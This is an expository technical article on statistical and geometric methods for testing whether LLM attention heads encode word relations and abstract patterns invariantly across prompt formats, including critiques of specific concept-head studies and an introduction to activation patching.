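The usual significance test for a correlation assumes that the observations are independent. With 550,725 independent pairs, a concept score of just 0.003 would be significant at the 5% level. But the pairs are not independent, because they come from only 1,050 prompts and each prompt is part of 1,049 pairs. One unusual prompt can therefore change 1,049 cosines. Diedrichsen and colleagues derive how errors in different entries of a dissimilarity matrix are related, and propose a way of comparing matrices that corrects for this relationship.

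A simpler solution is to shuffle the concept labels of the prompts rather than the entries of the matrix, then build a new design matrix and recompute the score. The researcher repeats this thousands of times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels. *Behaviorally-relevant features of observed actions dominate cortical representational geometry in natural vision* describes the same procedure for brain regions, with the rows and columns of the matrix shuffled together.

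The test needs at least seven stimuli (here, prompts), according to Nili and colleagues, because six can be arranged in only 720 ways. Their software requires 20. The four prompts in the example can be divided into two pairs in only three ways, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/3, even though the score is 0.85.

The choice of what to shuffle also matters. If each prompt gets a new label independently, the shuffled scores will be close to 0. The format-specific head, which scores 0.20, would easily pass this test, but passing only shows that its outputs are related to concept in some way.

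To test for sharing across formats, the researcher should keep the 50 prompts for each concept and format together and shuffle only the concept names within each format. For example, the French antonym prompts might all be relabeled "plural" while the English ones remain "antonym". Pairs that match in both concept and format still match after every shuffle, so the format-specific head keeps scoring about 0.20, and its real score doesn't stand out from the shuffled ones. Seven concept names can be arranged in 5,040 ways, so with one format's labels held fixed, the other two formats allow more than 25 million combinations.

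A significant result for these seven relations may still not extend to others. Schütt and colleagues address this by bootstrapping. They repeatedly draw a random set of conditions from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recompute the result each time to see how much it varies. When a condition is drawn more than once, they leave out the comparison between its copies, because any hypothesis would predict a perfect match there.

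The preprint of that study, *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021), shows that skipping this step can produce false positives. In one simulation, two hypotheses were equally good across 1,000 stimuli, but each experiment used only a random subset. Tests that considered only the variation between participants found a significant difference in up to 60% of cases, instead of the intended 5%. Adding participants made this worse. Writing more prompts for the same seven relations could be misleading in a similar way, because the score would become more precise without any new evidence about other relations.

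### Choosing heads and testing them on the same prompts

If none of the 5,120 heads in Llama 3.1 70B encoded concepts, about 256 would still pass a test at the 5% level. Brain researchers have the same problem when they test thousands of locations. They usually control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the significant results. A stricter option is to record the highest score of any head after each shuffle and accept only heads whose unshuffled score exceeds nearly all of these maximums.

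Opiełka and colleagues rank all the heads by concept score and take the top few, without applying a significance threshold. This procedure would select heads even in a model with no concept heads, so being selected is not evidence that a head encodes concepts.

Choosing heads by concept score also inflates their scores, because a head may rank highly partly by luck with the particular prompts. Opiełka and colleagues report that the summed outputs of their concept heads have a higher concept score than those of heads chosen for their effect on the model's answer. Some advantage was likely because they chose only the concept heads for high concept scores. Their steering experiments, which use different prompts, are a more independent check.

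The remedy is to choose heads on one set of data and score them on another. Nili and colleagues similarly suggest fitting brain models with adjustable parameters to a separate set of stimuli. For concept heads, a researcher could use held-out prompts for the same relations to test whether the score depended on particular words, or held-out relations to test whether the head encodes more than the original seven. Holding out a format tests invariance most directly. For example, a researcher could choose heads using English and French open-ended prompts and then test them on multiple-choice ones.

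Holding out concepts changes the ceiling. With three formats and 50 prompts per combination, the ceiling is 0.69 for five concepts and 0.87 for two. A head chosen on five concepts and tested on the other two would therefore seem to improve even if it were equally good on both sets. Dividing each score by its ceiling avoids this.

Seven concepts are also few to split for cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves as the test set in turn. Schütt and colleagues require at least six conditions, because a test set of fewer than three conditions has too few pairs to compare.

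## What invariance means, and what resembles it

A high concept score suggests that a head encodes concepts in a similar way across formats, but "a similar way" can mean several things. In their 2025 study, Opiełka and colleagues defined conceptual invariance for a concept such as "antonym" as

f(t(x)) = f(x) for every t in T

Here x is any input that expresses the concept. T is a set of transformations that change the input but keep the concept, such as translating the input into French or turning it into a multiple-choice question. The function f gives the network's encoding of an input. For a single head, f(x) is the vector the head outputs at the last token, and the equation holds if this vector stays the same under every transformation in T.

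Strictly, T is a group, so every transformation in it has an inverse that undoes it. Changes of prompt format fit this definition only roughly. For example, turning a multiple-choice question into an open one discards the wrong options, which can't be recovered from the open question. T can also include more than format changes. Replacing the pair *hot* and *cold* with *big* and *small* also preserves the concept, and if T includes all such replacements, an invariant head must output the same vector for every antonym prompt.

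No real head is exactly invariant. A head computes its output from a residual stream that differs from prompt to prompt, so two identical outputs would be a coincidence. Researchers instead measure how close the outputs are, usually by cosine similarity, which ignores the vectors' lengths. For the summed output of the three Llama 3.1 heads with the highest concept scores, Opiełka and colleagues found a mean cosine of 0.8 between prompts for the same concept in different languages, and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. They call this close to invariance but not perfect, and there is no agreed threshold.

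An experiment also can't show that invariance holds "for every t". One transformation that changes the output is enough to refute invariance, but testing three formats can't confirm it for all the others.

### Invariance without specificity

A head that outputs the same vector on every prompt satisfies the equation for every concept but encodes none of them. Invariance is therefore interesting only if the head is also specific, meaning that its output changes when the concept changes. Opiełka and colleagues checked for this and found lower cosine similarities between different concepts than within one concept.

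Neuroscientists divide up the terms differently. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, use three measures based on information theory:

- Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about a feature that the neural response removes.
- Specificity is the share of the response's variation that the feature explains.
- Invariance is high if other features explain little of the variation that remains once the feature of interest is known.

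The head that never changes has a sensitivity of 0 in this scheme, so what Opiełka and colleagues call specificity is closer to sensitivity. Pohl and colleagues also read dissimilarity matrices in these terms, taking large distances between categories as a sign of sensitivity to the category and small distances within a category as a sign of invariance to the differences among its members.

### Equivariance

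An encoding is equivariant if it changes with the surface form in a regular way:

f(t(x)) = g_t(f(x))

The rule g_t may depend on the transformation but not on the concept or the prompt. For example, shifting an image by ten pixels shifts the pattern of responses in the early layers of many vision networks by a matching amount. Invariance is the special case in which g_t leaves the representation unchanged.

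The earlier head that used its first two output numbers for open-ended prompts and its last two for multiple-choice ones is equivariant but not invariant. For both of its concepts, the same shift of two places turns the open-ended encoding into the multiple-choice one.

With few concepts, a claim of equivariance can be trivially true, because some rule will always fit. If a head's average output for each of seven concepts is a list of 128 numbers, some matrix will turn the seven open-ended averages into the seven multiple-choice ones, unless one of the open-ended averages is a linear combination of the others. The claim is only informative if a rule fitted on some concepts also predicts the others, and with seven concepts that rule has to be very simple, such as adding one fixed vector.

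In their 2026 study, Opiełka and colleagues suggest that function vectors are equivariant and concept vectors are invariant. A function vector is the summed output of the attention heads with the largest causal effect on the answer. Function vectors taken from French prompts push the model towards French antonyms, and those from multiple-choice prompts push it towards an opening bracket. Concept vectors push it towards similar answers whichever format they come from. This comparison measures the vectors' effect on the model's answers and doesn't test whether a single rule turns the open-ended function vectors into the multiple-choice ones.

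### A concept direction plus a format direction

The hardest case to recognise is a head that encodes the concept identically in every format but also adds a large signal for the format. Suppose its output is

f(x) = a·c + b·m

where c is a vector of length 1 that depends only on the concept and m is a vector of length 1 that depends only on the format. All these vectors are at right angles to one another. Let a = 1 and b = 3, so every output has length √10.

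| Pair of prompts | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Same concept, same format | 1 + 9 = 10 | 1 |
| Different concepts, same format | 0 + 9 = 9 | 0.9 |
| Same concept, different formats | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0.1 |
| Different concepts, different formats | 0 | 0 |

This head adds exactly the same antonym vector on open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, but its similarity matrix would show a bright block for each format and hardly any trace of the concepts. Cosine similarity weights each part of the output by its squared length, so a format part three times as long as the concept part counts nine times as much.

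This head is equivariant, because changing the format adds the same vector to its output whatever the concept. The output as a whole is therefore not invariant by the 2025 definition, but part of it is. If P is a matrix that keeps the concept directions and removes the format directions, then P f(t(x)) = P f(x).

A second head could add the same large format signal but have a separate direction for "antonym" in each format. Its cosines would match those in the table, except that prompts with the same concept in different formats would have a cosine of 0 instead of 0.1. This head's encodings of the concept have nothing in common across formats. But within multiple choice, its outputs still cluster by concept, as the first head's do, because prompts with the same concept have a cosine of 1 and prompts with different concepts have a cosine of 0.9. Clustering within one format is therefore not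 evidence of a shared encoding.

The concept score also doesn't establish whether a head encodes a concept the same way across formats. In the 2026 study's design, the head with the shared concept direction would score about 0.33, which a head with no format signal can reach without sharing anything across formats. The measures of Pohl and colleagues can't distinguish the two heads in the table's example. With two concepts and two formats, and ignoring the example words, each head has four distinct outputs, so both have a sensitivity of 1, a specificity of 0.5 and an invariance of 0. The values are the same because these measures depend on which outputs differ and not on the directions in which they differ.

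### Subtracting each format's mean

Format centring removes the format signal by subtracting a head's average output over all prompts in a format from each of its outputs in that format. In the example, the average for a format is 3m plus the mean of the concept directions, so the subtraction removes the format part entirely. With seven concepts, the cosine between prompts for the same concept in different formats rises from 0.1 to 1, and the cosine between different concepts becomes −0.17. For the head with separate directions in each format, the cosine for the same concept in different formats stays at 0.

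Subtracting one overall average would not work. With three formats, the format signals would then point away from one another, so the first head's prompts for the same concept in different formats would have a cosine of −0.31.

Centring requires every format to contain the same concepts in the same proportions. If all the multiple-choice prompts were about antonyms, the multiple-choice average would include the antonym direction, and subtracting that average would remove it. Centring also removes only a constant shift, so if the multiple-choice format rotated the concept directions, the centred outputs would still differ across formats.

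Another approach is to look for a subspace, a limited set of directions, in which the formats agree. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) does this for the residual stream instead of single heads. It uses prompts for five relations in three formats (symbolic, natural language, and question and answer), with the same solved examples in each format. It compares the formats by cosine similarity in the full residual stream, in a learned 73-dimensional subspace, and in everything outside that subspace. Inside the subspace, the formats aligned almost perfectly, and the activations clustered mainly by relation. The directions outside it retained more information about the format.

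This pattern would appear if each activation vector contained a concept component that stayed the same across formats while the rest of the vector changed. How strongly it supports that explanation depends on how the subspace was fitted. Five relations in three formats give fifteen average activations, and in a space of thousands of dimensions there is nearly always a projection that makes the three averages for each relation coincide. Alignment is much stronger evidence when it holds for relations and formats that were not used to fit the subspace. The three formats are also probably more similar to one another than an open question is to a multiple-choice one.

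### Training on one format and testing on another

A classifier can test for a shared concept direction without centring. The researcher trains a linear classifier to tell antonym from plural using a head's outputs on open-ended prompts, then applies it unchanged to multiple-choice prompts. In the example, the classifier for the head with shared directions learns to measure the output along the difference between the two concept directions. The format signal is at right angles to that difference, so it has no effect, and accuracy on multiple choice is 100%. For the head with separate directions in each format, accuracy is 50%, which is chance. A classifier trained on both formats together would reach 100% for both heads, so ordinary decoding can't distinguish them.

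The method has a precedent in neuroscience. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. After every 50 to 70 trials, the correct response to every image reversed without warning, which created two hidden contexts. The researchers trained a linear classifier to identify the context on some types of trial and tested it on the others. They called its accuracy on the others cross-condition generalisation performance, and counted a variable as abstract if that accuracy was higher than randomly placed activity patterns would give.

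Just after an image appeared, an ordinary classifier could identify the context from neurons in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex about 90% of the time. But a classifier trained on some conditions and tested on others did no better than chance. The neurons encoded the context differently in different types of trial.

Just before an image appeared, the context did generalise in all three areas that Bernardi and colleagues recorded from. They point out that a measure of clustering would have detected an abstract representation of context only in the hippocampus. In the two prefrontal areas, a consistent direction separated the contexts, but trials from the same context were not especially close together. A similarity matrix dominated by format could hide a concept in the same way.

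Cross-format decoding can also miss a shared direction. Suppose that in the open-ended format, antonym prompts score +1 and plural prompts score −1 along the classifier's direction, with the boundary at 0. If the multiple-choice format adds 3 to both, they score 4 and 2, and the classifier labels everything "antonym". Accuracy falls to 50%, even though the concepts still differ by the same amount along the same direction. Subtracting each format's mean first would fix this.

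### Comparing concept differences

Bernardi and colleagues also introduced the parallelism score, which such a shift does not affect. Within each format, the average plural output is subtracted from the average antonym output, and the score is the cosine between the two resulting vectors. Any signal that a format adds to both concepts cancels in the subtraction. The score is 1 for the head with the shared concept direction and 0 for the head with separate ones.

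In the monkey experiment, the researchers had no obvious way to pair the conditions, so they tried every pairing and reported the highest score. With prompts, the pairing is known (antonym with antonym, plural with plural), so there is no need to take a maximum, which would inflate the score. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) uses this simpler version, averaging the cosine over all pairs of concepts in two representation spaces.

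A high parallelism score doesn't guarantee that a classifier will generalise because, as Bernardi and colleagues note, the test conditions may lie much closer together than the training conditions. If the difference between antonym and plural kept its direction in multiple choice but shrank to a tenth of its length, variation from the example words could obscure it.

Both tests have worked on language models. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, gave Llama and Qwen models a text version of the monkeys' task with nonsense words in place of images. In some sessions, a model worked out from a single error that the whole rule had reversed. In these sessions, a classifier trained to identify the context on one pair of words was right 85.0% of the time on another pair, and the parallelism score was 0.495. In the other sessions,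 the figures were 75.4% and 0.407. So a classifier can generalise well even when the differences are far from parallel, and a score of 0.5 is not a failure. Zeng and Wang varied the words but not the prompt format, so they didn't measure how concepts are encoded across formats.

The table gives results for the two example heads and for an invariant head with no format signal, using two concepts and two formats.

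| Test | Question | Invariant head | Shared concept plus format | Separate concept in each format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of whole outputs, same concept in different formats | Does the whole output stay the same? | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Classifier trained and tested on all formats | Does the output carry the concept at all? | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The same cosine after format centring | Is the concept part the same, apart from a constant shift? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
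| Classifier trained on one format, tested on another | Can one fixed linear readout find the concept in both? | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Parallelism of concept differences | Does a change of concept move the output in the same direction? | 1 | 1 | 0 |

### Do function vectors contain a shared concept?

The function vectors in the 2026 study look much like the two example heads with a format signal. In Llama 3.1 70B, Opiełka and colleagues found a mean cosine of 0.90 between function vectors within a format type, but function vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice (MC) prompts were nearly orthogonal. They concluded that function vectors encode something like "antonym in MC format".

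An appendix reports a search for a more abstract concept inside the function vectors. Multiple choice requires extra steps, such as comparing the options, and separate heads might handle these. Of the heads with large causal effects, three ranked in the top ten for every format and six only for multiple choice. If function vectors contained a concept independent of format, the three shared heads would be the most likely place to find it.

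On multiple-choice prompts alone, the common heads' outputs clustered by concept, more strongly than those of the other six, although all the concepts were similar to one another. But the common heads' outputs for the same concept were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Opiełka and colleagues accept that the heads might superimpose concept and format features. They argue that if models encode concepts as directions, a shared concept should occupy a consistent subspace that cosine similarity can detect. Because the cosines were close to zero, they infer that no format-independent concept is linearly accessible.

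The worked example suggests that this inference is too strong. This objection comes from the example's arithmetic, not from the study or a published reply to it. A head can contain a concept direction that is identical in every format and that a linear classifier can decode perfectly, while its whole outputs have a cosine of only 0.1 across formats. Sorting the heads into groups doesn't separate the two signals if a single head carries both. The clustering within multiple choice and the value of 0.90 are consistent with either interpretation.

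"Nearly orthogonal" could describe a cosine of 0.1 or of 0, and the difference matters here. A first test is whether the average cosine across formats is higher for same-concept pairs than for different-concept pairs. If it is reliably higher, the formats share something about the concept, even if both averages are small. Equal averages give no sign of a shared concept.

Format centring would then show how much. If the paper's interpretation is right, centred outputs for the same concept in different formats should have cosines near 0, and a classifier trained on open-ended prompts should be at chance on multiple-choice ones. If the heads add a format signal to a shared concept, the cosines should be near 1 and the classifier should succeed. An intermediate result is quite possible, perhaps with some relations shared and others not. The recorded activations are enough to run both tests. Even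 if the results clearly supported a shared concept, the function vectors would still be variant by the 2025 definition, but a multiple-choice antonym vector, for example, would be better described as "antonym" plus "multiple choice".

One of the study's experiments gives some support to the shared-concept reading. The researchers copied head outputs from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended English prompts whose examples no longer showed a consistent relation. The most effective head raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.23 on average, so later layers could use something from the multiple-choice output in an open-ended prompt. In the opposite direction, the largest effect was only 0.02.

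This isn't decisive, because later layers might have learned to respond to two unrelated antonym directions, one for each format. It is also unclear how much of the 0.23 is due to the concept. Copying in the output for a different concept, such as plural, would show how much comes from a general signal to answer the question. A more direct experiment would subtract the multiple-choice average from a function vector and add the remainder to an open-ended prompt. If the antonym remainder made English antonyms more likely and the plural remainder did not, the heads would have to contain antonym information that the model can use in both formats.

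## Searching for heads that encode a concept across formats

The search for concept heads has five steps:

1. Choose several concepts and several formats, and write the same number of prompts for each combination.
2. Run every prompt through the model once and record the output of each attention head at the last token.
3. Compute a similarity matrix and a concept score for each head.
4. Rank the heads by concept score and keep the top K.
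5. For each prompt, add up the outputs of those K heads. The sum is the prompt's concept vector.

Most of the arithmetic is in step 3, which computes 2.8 billion cosines for 1,050 prompts across the heads of Llama 3.1 70B. But the model only has to process those prompts, and the search needs no training.

Summing the heads' outputs makes sense because all heads write into the same residual stream. But the sum gives more weight to heads with longer output vectors, whereas cosine similarity ignores length. The resulting concept vector can therefore be more or less invariant than the individual heads.

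K is usually small. In their 2025 study, Opiełka and colleagues kept three heads in both sizes of Llama 3.1. In 2026 they tried values from 1 to 50 for each model and kept the one that worked best for steering on antonym prompts. The best value was 1 for Llama 3.1 8B, so the concept vector in that model is the output of one of its 1,024 heads. It was 3 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 5 for the two large models.

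*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) searches in the opposite order, first selecting the heads whose activations affect the answer and then using similarity matrices to see what they encode. Its prompts list two pairs of tokens and then repeat the first token of one pair, so that the model has to supply the second. Each problem appears in two versions, with the order of the pairs swapped. The outputs of one group of heads were similar when the relevant pair was in the same place, even if the tokens differed. A search by concept score can also find heads that have no effect on the answer, so researchers need to test for that effect separately.

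The Amsterdam group has published three studies with this kind of search:

| | Word relations, 2025 | "Previous" and "next", 2025 | Word relations, 2026 | Abstract patterns, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 3 | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Formats | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Prompts | 450 | 300 | 1,050 | 1,200 |
| Models | 2 | 2 | 4 | 17 |
| Ceiling of the concept score | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Score of a format-specific head | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

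The last two rows are calculations from the designs, not results of the studies. The format-specific head encodes each concept separately in every format, and its other pairs fall in random order. Raw scores from different columns aren't comparable because the ceilings differ so much. For example, a score of 0.75 is possible in the first design but not in the third.

### Three word relations in Llama 3.1

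The first search used antonyms, categories (such as *table* and *furniture*) and translation. For antonyms and categories, the formats were open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English. For translation, they were English to French, German to Spanish, and multiple-choice English to French.

The best head scored 0.75, or 92% of the ceiling, which means a same-concept pair was more similar than a different-concept pair about 96% of the time. In this design, a head that shared its encoding between languages but not with multiple choice could score at most about 0.65, so the best head must share some of its encoding between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts.

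The concept vectors had a mean cosine similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Function vectors for open-ended prompts also clustered by concept in both languages, but those for multiple-choice prompts all clustered together regardless of concept.

Opiełka and colleagues used the same method to find heads that respond to other attributes, with one design matrix for each. The heads that best matched question type, or whether the answer was already in the prompt, were in early layers. Those that best matched concepts were in early to middle layers, and those that best matched the answer's language or form (a word or a letter) were in late layers.

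The researchers also varied the number of solved examples. With one example, the concept vectors grouped prompts mainly by surface form. Adding a second example changed the grouping most, and the result looked much like the grouping with five. The concept score and the model's average accuracy rose together up to about five examples and then levelled off.

This is weak evidence that a more invariant encoding improves accuracy, because both invariance and accuracy would rise as the task became clearer. A single pair such as *hot* and *cold* could illustrate "opposite" or "another word about temperature". A second pair rules out many of the other readings, which should help the model answer and make its encodings of prompts for the same concept more alike.

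The model answered 168 of the 300 open-ended prompts correctly. For many of the 132 it got wrong, the concept vectors still grouped with the right concept. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that these heads detect the concept and that later layers may or may not use it.

But many of the 132 errors may have little to do with the concept. The researchers compared the model's prediction with a single expected answer, so if they expected *bald* as the antonym of *hairy*, they would count *smooth* as an error. They mention ambiguous answers and uncertainty about particular words as possible causes. A more informative test would use only prompts where the model applied the wrong relation, such as giving a synonym instead of an antonym. If the concept vector still indicated "antonym" there, the model would have encoded the relation without acting on it.

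### "Previous" and "next"

The 2025 search found no comparable heads for "previous" and "next". The prompts for these concepts came in three forms. In the first, the answer came from a familiar list, so for "next" *Monday* gives *Tuesday* and *seven* gives *eight*. The second showed a row of letters, dots and a star, such as

. a c . * b . d

For "previous", the answer is the nearest letter before the star, which is *c*. For "next", it would be *b*. The third form used English words instead of letters.

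Llama 3.1 70B answered correctly 98% of the time on the lists and 62% on the rows. Choosing at random among the four letters or words would be correct 25% of the time. But no head scored above 0.16, which is 18% of the ceiling. Even for the best head, a pair of prompts for the same concept was more similar than a pair for different concepts only about 59% of the time. A format-specific head could score that high, so the result is not evidence of a shared encoding.

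In this design, a head that added a large format signal to a fully shared concept direction would still score about 0.48, so a strong format signal alone does not explain the low score. Differences between individual items could lower the score further, since the first form includes weekdays, months, letters and numbers. Averaging over the items, or training a classifier on one form and testing it on another, would reduce the effect of these differences.

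Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the model has no reusable linear encoding of "previous" or "next" and relies on other strategies. The search supports the narrower conclusion that no single head's output at the last token clearly separates the two concepts across these three forms. If the model has a more general concept, the search could miss it in several ways.

First, the score depends on how well a head distinguishes "previous" from "next". A head that encoded "neighbour in an ordered list" the same way for both would score about 0, even though it would represent something fairly abstract. Antonyms and categories have less in common, so they are easier to tell apart.

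Second, a head could apply the concept without producing similar outputs each time. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes attention heads that turn a number, month or day into the one after it, in models with up to 12 billion parameters. Because such a head's output depends on the item it has to produce, its outputs for *Tuesday* and *eight* could point in quite different directions, even though it performed the same operation on both prompts.

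Third, the shared computation may not be in the attention heads. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month is six months after August. They found that the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. Twenty-eight MLP neurons in layer 18 do this addition for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the residual stream from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. This worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without the copying.

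So the smaller Llama model reuses one mechanism for moving forward in several kinds of sequence, but that mechanism is in a component that a search of attention heads doesn't examine. Feucht and colleagues did not test rows of letters with a star, where the model has to find a position in the prompt and can't get the answer by adding. It is also debatable whether "the day after Monday" and "the letter after the star" are the same concept in two formats, or two tasks that English describes with one word. The word-relation formats have less of this problem, because the multiple-choice questions use the same kind of word pairs as the open-ended ones.

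Opiełka and colleagues mention a fourth possibility, that the model encodes the concepts nonlinearly.

They also tested "next" on letter-string puzzles, where if *abc* becomes *abd*, *ghi* should become *ghj*. They took the prompts from *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024), which includes versions with shuffled alphabets and with symbols in place of letters. Each prompt showed the alphabet and one solved example. Llama 3.1 70B solved almost none of the "previous" puzzles, so the researchers kept only "next", with 20 prompts per alphabet.

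| Alphabet | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Normal order | 35% | 4% |
| 2 letters moved | 10% | 4% |
| 5 letters moved | 5% | 4% |
| 10 letters moved | 0% | 4% |
| 20 letters moved | 0% | 4% |
| Symbols | 15% | 10% |

With only 20 prompts, 15% is three correct answers and 10% is two, so the results for the altered alphabets are hard to distinguish from chance. The concept vectors formed a separate cluster for each task. Opiełka and colleagues reasoned that if the model had a common encoding for ordered lists, the similarity would fall gradually as they moved more letters, but it did not. They suggest that the model fails to generalise to new alphabets because it lacks a reusable concept of "next".

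The puzzles add little support for this explanation. The three heads in these concept vectors came from the search for word relations, so there was little reason to expect them to encode "next". The model also failed most of the puzzles even with the normal alphabet, so it may often have failed to work out the task. One example may also be too few. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports that two small models, Qwen 3 4B and one from the Gemma family, largely solved the next-letter version when given two examples, though the previous-letter version remained harder.

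### Seven relations in four models

Opiełka and colleagues presented a larger search at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026. They added four relations (synonyms, cause and effect, past tenses and plurals) to the earlier three, and searched the two Qwen 2.5 models as well as the two Llama models. Most of the word pairs came from earlier research, but OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the pairs for categories and for cause and effect, such as *storm* and *flood*.

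In all four models, regardless of the number of heads, concept vectors had a higher concept score than function vectors, as expected given how the researchers selected the heads. Concept vectors also had a lower score for question type, which is more informative because the researchers did not select heads for a low score on it.

In Llama 3.1 70B, the similarity matrix of the concept vectors had a visible block for each concept, and each block included all three formats. The matrix of the function vectors had blocks for question types instead. The mean cosine similarity between prompts of the same question type was 0.55 for concept vectors and 0.90 for function vectors. Opiełka and colleagues read the 0.55 as a sign that the concept vectors still carry some surface information about the format.

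The size of that trace is the amount by which the mean cosine within question types exceeds the mean between them. The 0.55 doesn't measure this, because if the heads added a fixed vector on every prompt, it would raise all the cosines, including those between question types. Comparing the two means would be fair in this design because, in both groups, about one pair in seven shares a concept.

The researchers tested whether multiple-choice prompts form their own cluster only because the answer is a letter. They gave Llama 3.1 70B a version in which it has to write out the correct option. For *unveil*, the options are *optional*, *mild*, *sturdy* and *conceal*, and the correct answer is *conceal*. The function vectors for multiple-choice prompts still clustered by format, unlike the concept vectors, so letter answers don't explain the cluster. It could still come from the layout, or from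 the model being able to copy the answer from the prompt instead of recalling a word.

Because the search scored all seven relations together, Opiełka and colleagues suggest a separate search for each concept. To look for antonym heads, for example, a researcher could keep only the 146,175 pairs that include at least one antonym prompt and mark the 11,175 in which both prompts are antonyms. The ceiling would then be 0.46. Separate searches would also show whether some relations are encoded more consistently than others. Opiełka and colleagues think this is likely, and that consistency may depend on how often a relation occurs in the training text.

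### Abstract patterns in 17 models

Prompts for the same word relation can also share similar vocabulary, which is a drawback of using word relations. Abstract patterns avoid this problem because any words can fill them. The abstract-pattern task comes from *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition* (Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues, 2025), which compared people with eight open-weight models. Every model's intermediate layers grouped the sequences by pattern, and the grouping was stronger in models that did better on the task.

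In September 2026, Pinier and colleagues extended the analysis from layers to single heads. Each prompt gives three solved examples, then the first seven elements of a new sequence, and asks for the eighth. The examples follow the same pattern as the new sequence but use different words. In the pattern AAABAAA, the next element is B, so *hat hat hat risk hat hat hat* continues with *risk*. There are eight patterns, including ABABCDC (next D) and ABCDDCB (next A). The sequences consist of English words, German words or symbols, and the questions are open-ended or multiple-choice.

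The formats differ less here than in the word-relation studies. A multiple-choice prompt adds four options, but the model still answers with a word rather than a letter. In both formats, the right word has already appeared in the sequence, so the model never has to recall it from memory. A head could therefore encode a pattern the same way in both formats, yet fail to encode a concept the same way in an open antonym question and a lettered quiz, which differ more.

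Even this small change affected accuracy. Llama 3.1 70B was right on 90.0% of open-ended prompts with English words but only 68.5% of multiple-choice ones. On prompts with symbols, it was right at most a third of the time in either format. So a third of the data behind its concept scores comes from prompts it mostly failed.

The 17 models have between 3 and 72 billion parameters. Most are from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, and the others are Microsoft's Phi-4 and a Llama model that DeepSeek trained further. Their accuracy on the English multiple-choice prompts ranged from 25.0% to 87.5%. The study covers a much broader range of models than the earlier two, but its detailed results on where the concept heads are and what they encode come only from Llama 3.1 70B.

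In that model, the 150 heads with the highest concept scores were in layers 22 to 39 out of 80, with a median of 33. The 2025 study places the heads for word relations at a similar depth. The same heads may handle both kinds of concept, but similar depth is not enough to show this.

Heads that attended more to repeated elements, such as the second A in AAABAAA, tended to have higher concept scores (rank correlation of 0.45 across all heads). This is plausible, since the patterns differ only in which elements repeat and where.

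A high-scoring head may also encode only part of the pattern. Two of the patterns have two different words among their seven visible elements, two have three, three have four and one has five. A head that encoded only the number of different words, in the same way in every format, would fail to distinguish just 5 of the 28 possible pairs of different patterns. Its concept score would therefore be about 0.47, or 82% of the ceiling, even though it would not encode the pattern itself.

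Pinier and colleagues used two further measures on 73 of the 150 heads, all in layer 34 or later. One is the correlation mentioned earlier between a head's multiple-choice and open-ended similarity matrices, which averaged 0.401. If a head separated the eight patterns perfectly in both formats, but the two matrices had nothing else in common, the correlation would be about 0.32. The average is higher, so the heads must also tend to represent the same pairs of different patterns as similar in both formats. Some of this consistency could arise because certain patterns have similar numbers of different words.

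The other measure is a classifier that identifies the pattern from the combined outputs of the 73 heads. Its accuracy was 100% on multiple-choice prompts it had not seen in training, compared with 12.6% when the researchers shuffled the labels. Together, the heads therefore carry enough information to tell all eight patterns apart, which the number of different words could not do. A single head might encode much less.

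These two measures, like the concept score, don't prove that the heads encode a pattern in the same direction in both formats. The correlation between matrices ignores rotation, and the researchers trained and cross-validated the classifier only on multiple-choice prompts. Testing that classifier on open-ended prompts without retraining it would be a more direct check.

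## Do the invariant heads drive the answer?

The concept score is computed only from recordings, so it can't show whether a head influences the model's answer. To test this, researchers change the head's output and check whether the answer changes. They can replace the output with one from other prompts, remove it, or add an enlarged copy of it to the residual stream. These interventions give quite different results for concept heads.

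### Patching one head at a time

Activation patching requires a clean prompt and a corrupted one. In an antonym example from Opiełka and colleagues, the clean prompt pairs *hot* with *cold* and *big* with *small*, then ends with *clean*, so the model should answer *dirty*. The corrupted prompt replaces *hot* with *house* and *big* with *eagle*. Its examples no longer share a relation, so *dirty* becomes less likely.

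The researcher records a head's last-token output on many clean prompts and averages these outputs. The model then processes the corrupted prompt with this average in place of the head's own output. The head's effect on that prompt is

effect = P(*dirty*, with the head's output replaced) − P(*dirty*, without the replacement)

If the replacement raises the probability of *dirty* from 0.05 to 0.30, the effect is 0.25. The head's average indirect effect is the mean of these effects over many corrupted prompts and tasks.

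Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, introduced this score for heads during in-context learning. They corrupted prompts by shuffling the answers among the question words. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, they selected the ten heads with the highest average indirect effects. These heads attended mainly to the answers in the solved examples. A task's function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task's clean prompts.

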